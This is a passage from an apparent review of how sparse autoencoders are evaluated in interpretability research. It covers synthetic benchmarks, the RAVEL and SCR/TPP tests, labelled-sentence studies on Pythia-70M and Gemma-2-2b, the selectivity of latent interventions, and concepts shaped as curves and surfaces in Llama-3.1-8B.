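Chanin also made deliberately broken SAEs. In one, he shuffled the atoms, so each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He did the same to an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b. The last column of the table comes from RAVEL, which tests whether an experimenter can change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

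| SAE on Gemma-2-2b | Sparse probing | Automatic descriptions | SCR, 10 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |

Sparse probing and automatic descriptions use only the latents' activations, so the shuffle doesn't affect them. It doesn't affect MCC on directions either, because that score ignores the order of the atoms. An SAE could therefore get a good MCC and good probing results even though its latents and atoms are mismatched. $F_1$ would reveal the mismatch because it links each latent to a feature through its atom. The reconstruction error would also reveal it.

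This makes tests like RAVEL valuable on language models, but Chanin couldn't validate RAVEL on synthetic data because it requires intervening on a real language model. He couldn't validate automatic descriptions either, because they need text.

#### Do the synthetic findings hold on Gemma?

Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2b, assuming that scores on a good test should rise as an SAE trains. With 500 latents removed, SCR fell during training for all four SAEs, which fits the negative correlation on synthetic data. With ten latents removed, TPP scores rose during training on Gemma but had no correlation with MCC on synthetic data. With 500 removed, TPP scores fell on Gemma but had a correlation of 0.60 with synthetic MCC. Chanin's advice to avoid both tests is reasonable, but the TPP results also show that evaluating a test on synthetic data can lead to a different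 conclusion than evaluating it on a real model.

The synthetic results also vary with how the data is generated. Chanin repeated the check on three modified versions of SynthSAEBench-16k, in which features fired half as often, 1.5 times as often, or with more variable strengths. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He considers this difference too large to be noise from the choice of tasks, but he had only five trained SAEs per version. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range is weaker evidence of a real difference between versions than it appears.

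### Text with labelled concepts

Testing SAEs on real activations from text with known concepts avoids some of these problems. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate about 380,000 English sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b, trained SAEs on the activations, and tested the SAEs on another 1,007 sentences. They knew which concepts each sentence contained, but not which directions, if any, the models used to represent them.

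Their MCC therefore compares activations. For each possible label, such as "past tense", they find the latent whose value has the highest correlation with it. They average these correlations within each concept and then over the four concepts. The same latent can be the best match for several labels, so despite its name, this is a nearest-match score that starts from the concepts.

Supervised probes did much better than SAEs on this score. Among SAEs, TopK did well, as did a type trained on the differences between pairs of sentences. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

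Mueller and colleagues then made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often in the training sentences. The probes' scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, while the scores of the SAEs trained on differences barely changed even at a correlation of 1.

Splitting each concept among several latents would explain much of the SAEs' low scores. A sparse probe's accuracy typically stopped improving at about ten latents. If ten latents shared a concept equally, and the concept was present in half of the sentences, each latent would have a correlation of only 0.23 with it. Mueller and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a family of scores that includes DCI-D. They found that most latents helped to predict only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents.

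The evidence that individual latents each represent a single concept is weaker. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI-D can rise when an encoder has many latents per concept, even if every latent mixes concepts, and these SAEs have far more latents than labelled concepts. A latent could also respond to both tense and something that nobody labelled.

#### Identifying a concept and controlling it

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. They took the latent that best matched a label, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and ran the rest of the model. They then used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how strongly each label was present. They call a latent selective if the intended label changes much more than the labels of other concepts, and they measure this by dividing the change in the intended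 label by the sum of the changes in those other labels.

For TopK SAEs trained on weakly correlated concepts, the average selectivity was 0.84 on Pythia-70M and 0.45 on Gemma-2-2b. For plain ReLU SAEs, it was 0.29 and 0.25. At 0.29, the unintended changes added up to about 3.4 times the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other labels, so a typical unrelated label changed roughly 40% as much as the target. A few latents were far more selective than average.

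When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. The side effects therefore come from single latents, not from interactions between them.

Part of the problem may be how they chose the latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), whom they cite, found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Setting a latent to five times its normal maximum may also create activations that the model would never produce itself.

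Even so, the experiment shows a limit of any MCC based on activations. Changing a latent moves the activation along the latent's atom, and this kind of score doesn't use the atoms. Ground-truth MCC does, but even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee selective control, because later layers of the model may use one direction for several purposes.

### How realistic the synthetic data have to be

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't think synthetic data have to be fully realistic. They argue that the bottleneck must be the SAEs themselves, because SAEs also fall short on SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a straight direction. This is their reply to people who blame an SAE's failure on concepts that aren't straight directions.

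The experiment shows that SAE design is one bottleneck, but it can't rule out curved concepts as another, because the data contain none. The argument also holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than a language model in other ways. The crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues are probably harder, so failure on them is less informative. SynthSAEBench-16k may be easier or harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, how strongly they should correlate or how deep their hierarchies should be, and that there may be "unknown unknowns".

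The Matryoshka SAE came first in one test on SynthSAEBench and last in another. If width explains the difference, which SAE is best could depend on the number of features, and we would have to know how many features a language model has before applying either ranking to it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer positive evidence that their results transfer, because several patterns known from language models reappear in their synthetic data. Some of these patterns would appear in almost any data. Supervised probes detect features better than SAEs do, but the probes are trained on labels. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, as we would expect of any detector that fires more often. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, which is a more specific pattern but still weak evidence of transfer.

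The most informative pattern is that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct language model activations poorly but do well on SAEBench, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite. The same reversal appears in the true scores on SynthSAEBench. This comparison depends on SAEBench, and Chanin later found two of its tests unreliable. But he also found that SAEBench's measures broadly agree when SAEs are very different from each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was only 0.08. Synthetic data may therefore be a fair guide to large differences between types of SAE, but there is little evidence from language models for checking whether it is also a guide to small ones.

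The ranking by latent quality also held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the settings of the data, which makes it more likely to hold on a language model, whose settings nobody knows. But since quite different settings reproduce the ranking, reproducing it doesn't show that the standard settings are realistic.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Better settings wouldn't help with a concept that has no single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, for sentences that differed mainly in one continuous quantity. The activations for days of the week lie on a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle. Such shapes are called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's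 predictions gradually, so the model seems to use these shapes.

MCC has no single correct value for a concept that moves around a circle, because no pair of perpendicular axes describes the circle better than any other. Suppose the circle lies in the plane of two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$. An SAE with the atoms $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$ can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active latents, and so can an SAE whose four atoms are rotated by 45 degrees. If the experimenter lists $u$ and $v$ as the true features, the first SAE has an MCC of 1 and the second has 0.71. If the experimenter lists the rotated axes instead, the scores are reversed.

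The pairwise MCC of these two SAEs is also 0.71, even though neither is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement between real training runs arises this way. A low pairwise MCC therefore does not prove that either SAE has failed.

For manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues use a score that compares groups of atoms. It measures how much of a manifold an SAE can reconstruct with only a few latents, ideally as many as the dimensions the manifold spans in the surrounding space. They first tested it on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. With four shapes present at a time, TopK SAEs captured them best when $k$ was close to 4. With a larger $k$, each shape was spread across many partly redundant latents, an effect Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

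They also found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. In the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. A one-to-one score would treat each latent as a candidate for a separate feature, although together they represent a single quantity, the year.

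Nobody knows how much of a language model is structured this way. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and age, and they don't claim that all representations are sums of manifolds. A concept that is simply present or absent, such as Arabic script, may still be represented by a single direction, and the linear synthetic data remain a reasonable model for such concepts.
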